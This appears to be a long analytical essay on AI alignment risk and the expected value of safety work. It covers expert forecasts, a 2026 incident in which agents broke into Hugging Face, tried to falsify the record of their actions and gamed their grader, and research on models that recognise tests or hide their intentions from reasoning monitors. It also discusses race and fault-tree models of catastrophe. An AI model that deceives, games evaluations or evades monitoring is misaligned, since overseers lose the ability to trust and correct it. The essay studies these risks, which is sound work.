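Some of the researchers who know present models best think these models are easier to align than later ones will be. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer early in 2026: "We're still doing alignment 'on easy mode' since our models aren't really superhuman yet." His colleague Evan Hubinger, who looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's alignment work, agreed that the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody had yet seen how well present methods would work on them.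 Greenblatt said that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

Mistakes by human judges would then be a much bigger problem. An engineer can read a short program a model has written, but if the model designs a factory or a new kind of computer chip, the engineer may only be able to tell whether the design looks right.

The investigation of the July incident ran into this problem. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to let AI agents do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case its summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR found no sign that Sol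 was lying but couldn't rule this out. OpenAI's terms also kept the investigators from studying how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

The same researchers have reasons for hope. Like Shah, Leike argued that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Hubinger pointed to the practice of deliberately building misaligned models to test remedies on. Another approach is to have weaker, trusted AIs monitor stronger ones. Greenblatt said that simple versions of this had worked better than he expected, though researchers had put less effort into it than he had hoped.

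David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, went much further in January 2026, when he cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He thought current models were better aligned than he had expected, and he was hopeful about using AIs to oversee other AIs. His baseline is close to a scenario in which developers apply today's methods but never improve them, so he gives those methods a great deal of credit. His estimate covers only extinction, not other existential catastrophes.

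Greenblatt wrote that the existential risk from misalignment could be as low as 7%, but only if governments had the will to coordinate and developers invested heavily in safety. He described the risk as "very elastic to how much people try". Dalrymple expects about the same level of risk even if alignment research makes no more progress.

Nothing in 2026 settles this disagreement, because it concerns systems that didn't exist at the time of the estimates. Dalrymple's estimate also came six months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in should worry someone who expected present methods to work without much further thought, but less than a similar incident in which nobody could reconstruct what the agents had done. Leike's own summary was that a problem can be solvable but not yet solved.

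### Models that recognise a test

If developers can't check an AI's work, they can still put it in a tempting situation and see what it does. This works only if the AI doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on texts describing how safety tests work. Those models then refused harmful requests more often in the tests, but the texts may have taught them only what a test looks like. He cites another experiment in which monitoring became less reliable when the agents were aware of it.

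A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is harmful, meaning it would do serious damage if it thought it could get away with it. A harmless model passes every test. A harmful one passes every test it recognises as a test, and half of those it mistakes for real situations. The table gives the chance that a model is harmful after it has passed every test.

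| Share of tests that a harmful model recognises | After 10 tests | After 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 13% | 0.15% |
| 99% | 19% | 13% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

Ten passes are almost enough to prove the model harmless if it never recognises a test, but even a hundred are no evidence of that if it always does. If it recognises only some tests, running more helps only when some are realistic enough to fool it, so repeating the same obvious test another thousand times would add very little.

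In July, by contrast, knowing that they were being scored made the agents behave worse, because they spent days working out how to please the grader. OpenAI calls such reasoning metagaming. So a model that knows it is being tested may hide its faults or show faults that it wouldn't have elsewhere. Either way, the result is a weaker guide to how it would behave when nobody is scoring it.

Großmann also reports a mathematical result that no finite number of observations can, in general, certify that a system is aligned in every situation it might encounter. The result holds in the worst case, but it doesn't make failure likely. Finite observations can't certify a surgeon either, yet we still have good reason to trust some surgeons more than others.

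Reading a model's written reasoning can partly solve the problem. The agents at Hugging Face tried to falsify the record of their actions, but they didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. The investigators suspected this was because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning. Developers could easily lose this advantage. Großmann cites research in which training models against a monitor of their reasoning encouraged them to conceal their intentions.

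### What would count as evidence

Greenblatt's forecasts can be checked in April 2027. If models stop overselling their work even where experts struggle to judge it, he will have been too pessimistic, and the people who trust ordinary development will have a much better case. He will have been right if only the obvious faults disappear, and customers may then not notice anything wrong. To find out, researchers need tasks where a model's work can later be checked against the truth, such as reviewing a dataset in which they have hidden a serious flaw or planning an experiment that another team has already run in secret.

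Developers could also simulate the problem of overseeing superhuman AI while people can still check the results. For example, a developer could train a strong model in chemistry using only feedback from people who know little chemistry, then have expert chemists check its work. If the model did honest work on points its trainers couldn't have judged, that would suggest that present methods carry over to AI that nobody can fully check. If it had learned to impress the trainers with bad chemistry, Leike's "easy mode" would be ending sooner than the optimists expect.

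Another good test would give a large group of agents impossible tasks, this time with ordinary product instructions and no way to reach the outside world. It would be encouraging if most agents ignored or reported the first one to suggest cheating. That result would also support Law's view, because it would show that models can acquire human scruples about joining a mob.

The strongest evidence against optimism would be an AI that pursues an aim nobody gave it, keeps that aim across tasks and hides it from people, because corner-cutting under pressure wouldn't explain that behavior. METR saw little sign of it in July, although the terms of the investigation left the agents' wider motives largely unexplored. If much more capable models also show no sign of it, pessimists should lower their risk estimates, as long as developers haven't trained those models to keep their reasoning looking innocent.

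## How an unaided chance of success changes the expected value of safety work

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. A raffle ticket with a 30% chance of winning $1,000 has an expected value of $300. Donors can estimate the expected value of AI safety work by multiplying the chance that it turns a bad outcome into a good one by how much better the good one would be. That chance must exclude cases where AI would have gone well anyway.

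### The basic formula

Let q be the unaided chance, the probability of a good outcome at some stated level of effort with nothing added. Let V be the value at stake, meaning how much better a good outcome is than a bad one. More work makes no difference to the cases that would have gone well. Of the cases that would have gone badly, which are a share 1 − q of the total, it rescues some share r. The gain is therefore:

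(1 − q) × r × V

For example, if q is 40% and a programme prevents 5% of the failures that would otherwise occur, it changes the outcome in 3% of all cases (0.6 × 0.05), so its expected value is 3% of V.

An analyst who assumes that AI will go badly without the programme sets q to zero and gets r × V, or 5% of V in this example. This overstates the gain by a factor of 1/(1 − q). The factor is only about 1.1 when q is 10%, which is roughly Wentworth's estimate if researchers keep whatever seems to work. It is 2 when q is 50%, close to Christiano's "coin flip" for developers who build AI as fast and as easily as they can. It is 10 when q is 90%, Shah's 2019 figure if the safety field disappeared but its past work remained. Dalrymple's estimate, which assumes no further progress on alignment and counts only extinction, would give a factor between 12.5 and 20.

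The numbers q and r must refer to the same baseline. In the invented case of Maria and Tom, the large new programme raised the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 93%. It removed three of the ten remaining percentage points of risk, so r was 30%. Someone who remembered the 30% but forgot what the present safety teams achieve would put the programme's gain at 30 points instead of three. A direct estimate of the rise from 90% to 93% already accounts for q, so it shouldn't be multiplied by 1 − q again.

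### Easy, tractable and hopeless worlds

If r stays the same, safety work is worth less when q is higher. But evidence that changes someone's estimate of q will often change their estimate of r too, so a higher q does not always make safety work less valuable.

We don't know how hard alignment is. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe, allows that the problem could be "easy, trivial or nonexistent" for AIs of roughly human level, and also that it could be fiendishly hard. A simple way to represent this uncertainty is to divide the possibilities into three kinds of world. In easy worlds, AI goes well unaided. In hopeless worlds, it goes badly whatever anyone does. In tractable worlds, it goes badly unaided, but a given programme of work raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. Here are three people's invented opinions:

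| | Easy | Tractable | Hopeless | Unaided chance (q) | Share of bad cases rescued (r) | Gain from the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 3.75% | 3 points |
| Ben | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 6% | 3 points |
| Carla | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 2% | 1 point |

Ana is much more pessimistic than Ben, but they should value the programme equally because they agree about how often it could help. Ben and Carla have the same q, but the programme is worth three times as much on Ben's view because Carla thinks alignment will probably either solve itself or prove impossible.

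Good news about AI can make further safety work more or less valuable. Suppose someone learns that language models pick up a clear idea of honesty from human writing. She has more reason to work on safety if this persuades her that a problem she thought hopeless is tractable, and less if it persuades her that a problem she thought tractable is easy. Garriga-Alonso draws the second conclusion from the good behaviour of today's assistants, but the same evidence could support the first.

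The value of the next unit of safety work depends on how likely it is to change the outcome. When a town raises its flood wall by ten centimetres, the extra height helps only if the water rises above the old wall and stays below the new one. To decide whether to build it, the town needs to know how common floods of that height are, not just that the old wall would hold back nine floods in ten.

The next unit of work usually achieves less than the average unit because people tend to do the most useful things first. Suppose each doubling of the number of safety researchers prevents another 5% of the failures that would occur if nobody worked on the problem. Ten doublings take the field from one researcher to about 1,000 and prevent half of those failures, an average of 0.05 percentage points per researcher. The next doubling would take about 1,000 more researchers, and the first of them would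 add only about 0.007 points. A donor who divided the field's total achievement by its size would therefore overestimate the value of a new recruit about sevenfold.

### When effort does harm

So far, the worst that safety work could do was nothing. Now suppose that it costs a share h of V in the worlds that were safe anyway. The net gain, as a share of V, is then:

(1 − q) × r − q × h

The net gain from safety work is positive only while q, the chance of success without it, is below r/(r + h). If the work turns 10% of bad outcomes into good ones (r) and reduces the value of outcomes that would have been good anyway by 1% (h), the limit is about 0.91. At a q of 50%, the net gain is 4.5% of V, the value of a good outcome. At 90%, it is 0.1%, and at 95% the work does more harm than good. Someone who is very confident that AI will go well therefore has reason to look closely at even small side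 effects.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many possible side effects of campaigns to pause AI development. A temporary pause might become a permanent ban, so that people never get the benefits of AI. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or into secret military programmes. Governments might build a system of control to enforce the pause and become more totalitarian. If nobody heeded calls for a pause and nothing terrible happened, the public might also ignore a later, better-founded warning.

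Technical safety work can backfire by making developers bolder. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors should accept even more. According to the paper, spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. If a company will launch its AI as soon as the risk falls to 20%, better techniques let it launch sooner, but at the same 20% risk. If a more careful rival would otherwise have launched first, the techniques have made the world more dangerous.

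### Karnofsky's charge against friendliness work

The best-known claim that work on friendly AI could increase the danger comes from Karnofsky (2012). He was then helping to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute. He thought the institute's work on friendliness would most likely have no effect on the risk of human extinction, but that any effect it did have would increase the risk.

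He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a vastly powerful AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked its formal argument that the AI's goals were friendly. He put the chance of disaster if the institute switched it on at more than 90%. A proof can contain an error or use a wrong definition of safety, and complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

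Karnofsky also thought there was a safer alternative, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. An agent carries out the action that scores highest. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, since practically all software did, and he accused the institute of encouraging people to build agents.

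This could make successful research harmful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tool has a 20% chance of causing disaster, an agent built without a theory of friendliness has a 99% chance, and an agent built with one has a 90% chance. If the first advanced AI is equally likely to be a tool or an agent, and no theory exists, the risk is 59.5%. The institute then publishes a theory that works as intended. It makes agents safer but also more tempting to build, so the chance that the first advanced AI is an agent rises from 50% to 65%, and the overall risk rises to 65.5%.

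Karnofsky had another reason to doubt that the work was needed. He thought friendliness might end up "naturally and subtly baked in" to any successful AI, because programmers judged the intelligence of Apple's assistant Siri by how helpful it was to people. This is an early version of the view that ordinary development will produce friendly AI. He thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

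The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had not clearly answered in print. Yudkowsky's response, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, addresses only the distinction between tools and agents. Events have since counted against Karnofsky's view on that subject. Developers turned language models into agents because customers will pay for an AI that finishes a job, and they didn't need a theory of friendliness to encourage them.

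His point about testing has lasted better. But it mostly concerns a project that relies on getting a theory right the first time, and much of today's safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers who train a model, find a fault and try to fix it have the kind of feedback he thought the institute lacked, so his 2012 argument is not a sound estimate of the harm their work does.

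### Near misses

Safety work might also turn a bad outcome into a worse one. An AI that is indifferent to people might kill everyone, which would at least end suffering. An AI with almost the right values might keep people alive in terrible conditions. For example, if developers made an AI value human life but not freedom from pain, it might keep everyone alive for as long as possible, even people who begged to die.

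Suppose a good future has a value of 100, extinction 0 and a near miss of this kind −500. A programme that turns 10% of the cases that would have ended in extinction into good futures adds an average of 10 units per case. If it turns another 1% of them into near misses, it loses five of those units, and at 2% it loses all ten. This break-even point doesn't depend on q, because both the rescues and the near misses come from cases that would have gone badly. A high q reduces the programme's expected benefit and harm in the same proportion.

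Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often near misses would happen or how bad they would be. The worry, like Yudkowsky's argument about fragile values, applies mainly to an AI that runs the world. If an AI leaves people in charge, they could notice the mistake and correct it.

Near misses could also happen without deliberate effort. Models already learn some human values from their training text, and an AI that kept only some of them would be a near miss. Further work would then be worth more than the simple formula implies, because turning a near miss into a good future gains 600 units on this scale instead of 100.

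### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures can be dangerous even when they work as intended. They start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. You shouldn't give her the chalk, because it won't prevent the fall but will help her get higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

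They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly occur at some point. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
- If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
- If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

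It follows that we shouldn't provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks wrong. They challenge readers to decide which premise to give up.

People who think AI may well be friendly without deliberate effort will reject the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that optimists need safety to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt it can, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. Near-perfect safety also requires very precise control, while a powerful system can do enormous damage almost at random. Even if safeguards are usually strong enough, a brief lapse could be fatal, and a later lapse would involve a more powerful AI.

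These reasons to expect failures don't make failure certain, but part of the argument holds even without certainty. Suppose an AI without a safety measure would fail early and kill 10,000 people. With the measure, it has a 90% chance of never failing and a 10% chance of failing later and killing a million. The measure prevents nine failures in ten, yet it raises the expected number of deaths from 10,000 to 100,000. It would have to prevent 99 in 100 to keep that number at 10,000. A donor should therefore ask both how many failures a measure prevents and how much worse it makes the ones that remain.

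This is a problem for ordinary product development too. A company that fixes the faults its customers notice keeps its AI in use and makes people willing to trust it with more, so it also gives the climber chalk. If the argument worked, it would support stopping the climb rather than leaving safety to the market. It applies much less to measures that limit the damage from a failure, which the authors compare to a net under the climber. They discuss these measures as a separate reply, which they think also faces serious difficulties.

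Cappelen and colleagues also consider the reply that a serious failure would teach us more than a minor one. Shah expects developers to learn from small failures, but they benefit from a lesson only if they act on it, which usually means adding a safety measure. The argument for letting small failures happen would count against adding one after each failure.

### What a year's delay costs

Delay is a kind of safety effort with an obvious drawback, because people must wait for any benefits of AI. If a year's delay loses 1% of V and turns 5% of the bad cases into good ones, it raises expected value when (1 − q) × 5% is more than 1%, or when q is below 0.8. (This counts the loss in every case. If the loss occurs only when AI goes well, the limit rises to about 0.83.) If a year's delay lost only 0.1% of V, it would raise expected value whenever q was below 0.98. If it lost 5%, it would never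 raise expected value.

How much value a year's delay loses depends on whose lives count. The loss is tiny from an impersonal point of view, which gives full weight to everyone who might ever live. If a good future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout, a year's delay loses a billionth of V. If that delay turns 5% of bad outcomes into good ones, it is worthwhile unless the chance of a bad outcome is already below one in 50 million.

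Bostrom took the impersonal point of view in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). In his 2026 paper, he summarizes the result as showing that even very long delays in technological development can in theory be best if they reduce existential risk. On this view, the unaided chance of success, q, hardly matters to whether to delay, because even a q of 99% leaves far more to gain from safety than from speed.

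In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the people who are already alive. They can't wait a billion years. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might develop medicine that would have saved them. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation may kill him, but without it the disease will, and he may die while waiting for a better surgeon.

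### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people a longer expected life as long as:

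(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Launching is better than never launching at any risk below 97.1%, so an unaided 3% chance of success would be enough. This result depends heavily on the extra centuries. If superintelligence only raised the average from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33.3%.

A calculation based on average lifespans also leaves out how the years are distributed among people. Launching would pass the same test if it were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% their 1,400 years, since the average would be 42. Most people would find that monstrous. They might feel differently about a gamble in which everyone lives or dies together, but the calculation is the same for both.

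Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a risk of 97%, because people can usually do better by waiting while researchers reduce the risk. How long they should wait depends on the risk at the start, which is 1 − q if they launch now, and on how fast it falls. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
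|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The yearly fall in risk is relative, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk down to 18%. A year's wait would then add two percentage points to everyone's chance of surviving the launch. But in the model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. Four-fifths of them would have reached the good future if the launch had gone ahead, so the wait also lowers the average person's chance of reaching it by about two points. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, so the best wait is short.

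The model overstates how many people die during short waits. It gets its 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over time, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people. At that rate, the first year of waiting in the same example would save more than three times as many people as it lost. The gap narrows over longer waits, because the people now alive will grow older and die at a higher rate.

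Some people care less about benefits the further off they are, so Bostrom also tries discounting future years of life by 3% a year. Life centuries from now then counts for almost nothing, which gives people less reason to risk the life they have. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the advice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Giving extra weight to the worst off generally favors launching sooner, because the old and the sick have the least time left.

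In a more realistic version, Bostrom separates the time before developers can build superintelligence from any pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers get the real system to study. In many cases, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

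In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's 2026 paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work and says that his results don't by themselves imply any particular policy. He hasn't withdrawn his 2003 result. His conclusions differ between the two papers because he counts different people in each. Suppose that AI has a 95% chance of going well and that a year's research would cut the remaining risk by a tenth. The 2026 model favors launching at once, while the impersonal view favors waiting, because half a percentage point of V is worth far more than the year lost.

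Safety research is still a good investment for someone who cares only about people now alive, especially if they want superintelligence soon. Research that doesn't slow development doesn't add to their wait, and it can shorten the best wait before launch. On the model's assumptions, when the starting risk is 50%, raising the rate of safety progress from 10% to 50% a year cuts that wait from 9.4 years to 3.9 and the risk at launch from about 19% to about 3%.

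### Does a high chance make the work pointless?

Some people who expect AI to be friendly by default conclude that little alignment research is left to do. They can argue for this by treating AI as a bet. If it has a 70% chance of producing 1,000 units of value and a 30% chance of destroying 1,000, its expected value is +400, so we should go ahead.

Suppose success would gain 1,000 units of value and failure would lose 1,000. A 70% chance of success without safety work then gives building AI an expected value of 400 units. That may be a reason to build AI rather than never build it, provided that the possible gains and losses really are the same size. There is still reason to improve the odds, because raising the chance of success from 70% to 71% would add another 20 units. Similarly, if you had an illness with a 70% chance of clearing up by itself that would otherwise kill you, you would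 still want treatment.

Safety work can still add a lot of value when the forecast is fairly optimistic. In 2019, Christiano estimated a 10% loss that a concerted effort could halve. This puts 1 − q at about 0.1 and r at about 0.5, so the effort would be worth about 5% of everything at stake.

A high q can still change whether a particular project is a good use of money. Consider a $10 million project that would rescue one in a million of the bad cases, and count only the lives of the eight billion people now alive:

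| Unaided chance (q) | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,000 | $1,250 |
| 50% | 4,000 | $2,500 |
| 90% | 800 | $12,500 |
| 99% | 80 | $125,000 |

Counting future generations as well would make the cost per life much lower in every row. But a large V doesn't make every doubtful project worth funding, because r needs evidence just as q does. Nobody can work out from the value of the future alone whether a project rescues one bad case in a million or one in a billion. Some of the Singularity Institute's supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this as a form of "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger gets your money by promising an absurdly large reward that you can't quite rule out. He noted that the institute's leading figures rejected the argument too.

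### Where the effort could go instead

As the unaided chance of success, q, rises, other work may become a better use of the same money long before safety work becomes worthless. Suppose one programme would prevent 0.2% of the cases where AI would otherwise go badly, and another, at the same cost, would cut the risk of an equally terrible engineered pandemic by 0.06 percentage points. The AI programme does more good only if q is below 70%. At a q of 90%, it does a third as much good as the pandemic programme.

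Garriga-Alonso thinks something like this has already happened. With less need to worry about alignment, he would turn to what he calls the world's actual biggest problems. These include ending factory farming and stopping its spread, protecting the welfare of digital minds, and preventing bioterrorism. He also wants people to ensure that nobody becomes "God-Emperor Forever", stop economic incentives from destroying everything of value, and work out where people will find meaning if AI takes over their work.

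He left out global health and poverty. If advanced AI arrives and power is well distributed afterwards, he expects economic growth to solve those problems. If power is badly distributed, he thinks the sick and the poor will suffer whatever we do. In effect, he considers only futures where these problems are easy or hopeless, which ignores the people who are ill or poor today, whom a donor can help before any of this happens.

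Several of his causes still involve AI, and a higher chance of alignment makes some of them more important. A dictator can use AI to hold power permanently only if the AI does what he wants. In this example, let q be the chance that AI is obedient, and suppose someone would use obedient AI to seize permanent power in a tenth of cases. Work that prevents 1% of these seizures lowers the chance of disaster by q × 0.1 × 1%, while alignment work that prevents disaster in 1% of the cases where AI would be disobedient lowers it by (1 − q) × 1%. If q is 50%, the alignment work is worth ten times as much. If q is 90%, the two are almost equal, and above about 91% the work against dictators is worth more. This assumes that both disasters are equally bad.

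The case for moving to another cause also depends on what the estimate of q assumes. Garriga-Alonso's estimate assumes that developers keep up the obvious safety work. It could justify sending the next thousand researchers to other causes, but not moving the people who do that work now, because q would be lower without them.

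## Risk analyses that leave the possibility out, and those that include it

Most models of AI risk contain an assumption about what happens if nobody tries to make AI safe, although their authors don't always state it. A reader can find the assumption by setting every safety measure in the model to zero. Published analyses then give different results:

- In some, disaster becomes certain, because of the way the authors defined safety.
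- In others, the authors say openly that they are assuming no countermeasures. Karnofsky and Cotra do this.
- In the rest, AI still has some chance of going well.

An analyst who leaves out q, the chance that friendly AI arrives without deliberate effort, may misjudge the size of the risk and still give good advice. In other cases, including q changes the advice.

### A race in which zero safety means certain disaster

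In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

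If the winner takes no precautions, s is 0 and the probability of disaster is 1. The model has no term for an AI that turns out well even though its makers were careless.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

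Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If there are n teams with enmity e, and no team knows how capable any team is, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or total safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, each team chooses 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises the risk to 67%. With two teams, halving the enmity eliminates the risk.

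More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams have more information. If the two teams in this example learn their own capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble.

### Adding an unaided chance to the race

A simplified race with invented numbers shows the effect of q. Two teams each choose to be careful, with a safety level of 0.9, or hasty, with a safety level of 0.5. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a hasty team beats a careful one 80% of the time. A team gains only if it wins without causing a disaster.

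When q is zero, two careful teams each succeed 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.9). If one became hasty, it would win more often but succeed only 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5), so neither has a reason to switch. The risk of disaster is then 10%.

Two hasty teams are also stable when q is zero, because each succeeds 25% of the time and would succeed only 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9) if it alone became careful. The risk when both are hasty is 50%, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the teams start out trusting each other to be careful.

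If q rises to 50%, half of the disasters no longer happen. The risk falls from 10% to 5% if a careful team wins, and from 50% to 25% if a hasty team wins. But a careful team with a careful rival can now raise its chance of success from 47.5% to 60% (0.8 × 0.75) by becoming hasty. The only stable arrangement is therefore two hasty teams, with a risk of 25%. For teams that used to be careful, the risk rises from 10% to 25%, even though AI is half as dangerous at each level of safety. For teams that were already hasty, it falls from 50% to 25%.

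Carefulness stops being stable when q passes one in seven, or about 14%. At that point the risk jumps from under 9% to about 43%, and it doesn't return to the original 10% until q reaches 80%.

The teams act on what they believe about q, which may be wrong. The table assumes that they start out careful:

| What the teams believe q is | What q really is | What they do | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
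| 0% | 0% | Stay careful | 10% |
| 0% | 50% | Stay careful | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | Become hasty | 25% |
| 50% | 0% | Become hasty | 50% |

Unjustified optimism is the most dangerous case and unjustified pessimism the safest. This doesn't justify misleading developers about the risk, but it does mean that claiming AI is safe by default can make it less safe if developers believe the claim.

Adding q to the formula for teams that don't know anyone's capability has a similar effect. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability q + (1 − q)s, and the teams choose a safety level of μ/(en) − q/(1 − q), or zero if that is negative. (The upper limit is still 1.) Here are the results for two teams when μ and e are both 1, beside those for the simplified race:

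| q | Risk in the simplified race, starting from careful teams | Safety level in the original model | Risk in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.39 | 55% |
| 20% | 40% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 33% | 33% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 0 | 20% |

In the original model, a higher q at first raises the risk because it encourages teams to drop precautions. Dropping one becomes less likely to end in disaster, and winning becomes more attractive because the winner's AI is more likely to work. A higher q starts to reduce the risk only once the teams have no precautions left to drop.

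Armstrong and colleagues advise teams to build trust, share discoveries and merge. That advice holds as long as the teams take some precautions, because fewer teams and less enmity then lead to more safety. If the teams take none, a small reduction in rivalry makes no difference.

They reasonably kept the model simple, since studying how rivalry affects caution required only a risk that grows as teams skimp on safety. But the model isn't evidence that careless development would certainly end in disaster, because they assumed this at the start.

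### A branch for AI that makes itself safe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to study accidents at places such as nuclear power plants. It starts with the disaster and works back through the events that would have to happen first. In their tree, a superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if all of these conditions hold:

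- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- People build an AI that can do this.
- Containment fails, and the AI becomes powerful enough to take over the world.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

So an AI could come to have safe goals without any human measure, by changing its goals itself. Barrett and Baum had in mind the view that sufficiently intelligent minds become altruistic and cooperative.

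The tree has no obvious place for an AI whose goals were safe from the start, whether by luck or because it learned them from human writing. Barrett and Baum list "no attempt" as one way human attempts can fail, so if nobody tries to make the goals safe, that condition holds even if the goals happen to be good. A reader could stretch the branch about the AI's own efforts to cover these cases, but adding a condition that the AI's goals are not already safe would be clearer. If the goals had a 30% chance of already being safe, the added condition would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 30%, provided the other conditions stayed as likely as before.

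Barrett and Baum's tree leaves out the possibility that friendly AI arrives without deliberate effort because they took its structure from the existing literature. Wentworth didn't publish his essay on alignment by default until four years later. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought rigorous estimates would need much more research, so adding this possibility can't reverse a numerical conclusion. It does change which questions a researcher should ask.

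Their tree also counts a world run well by machines as a success, because they assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe.

### Putting numbers on the branch

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) assigns probabilities to part of the tree to compare the opinions of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. It estimates three of the probabilities and sets the other three to 1 for convenience.

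Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about all three conditions that Baum and colleagues estimated. Bostrom warns that an AI might behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong. Goertzel expects an AI with bad values to reveal them before it learns to deceive anyone, which would make the AI easier to contain. Bostrom also thinks it is very hard to give an AI human values, while Goertzel thinks it is only somewhat harder than teaching it other concepts.

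They also disagree about whether an AI with bad values would keep them. Bostrom, like Dung, expects it to keep its goals. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might come to share certain values, such as joy, growth and choice.

The last two rows of the table are not in the paper but follow from its figures:

| | Bostrom's arguments | Goertzel's arguments | The two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
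| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 55% |
| The AI does not give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 51% | 10% | 25% |
| Risk if nobody tried to give it safe goals | 57% | 25% | 46% |
| Reduction in risk from trying | 6 points | 15 points | 21 points |

These numbers came from Baum and colleagues, not from Bostrom or Goertzel. In the combined column, they gave more weight to whichever argument they found more convincing. They mostly sided with Goertzel on the first two conditions, but they gave a weight of 90% to Bostrom's view that an AI would keep its goals.

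If nobody tried to contain the AI or give it safe goals, the outcome would depend on whether it gave itself safe goals. The chance of that would be 5% based on Bostrom's arguments, 50% based on Goertzel's and 9.5% based on the combined figures.

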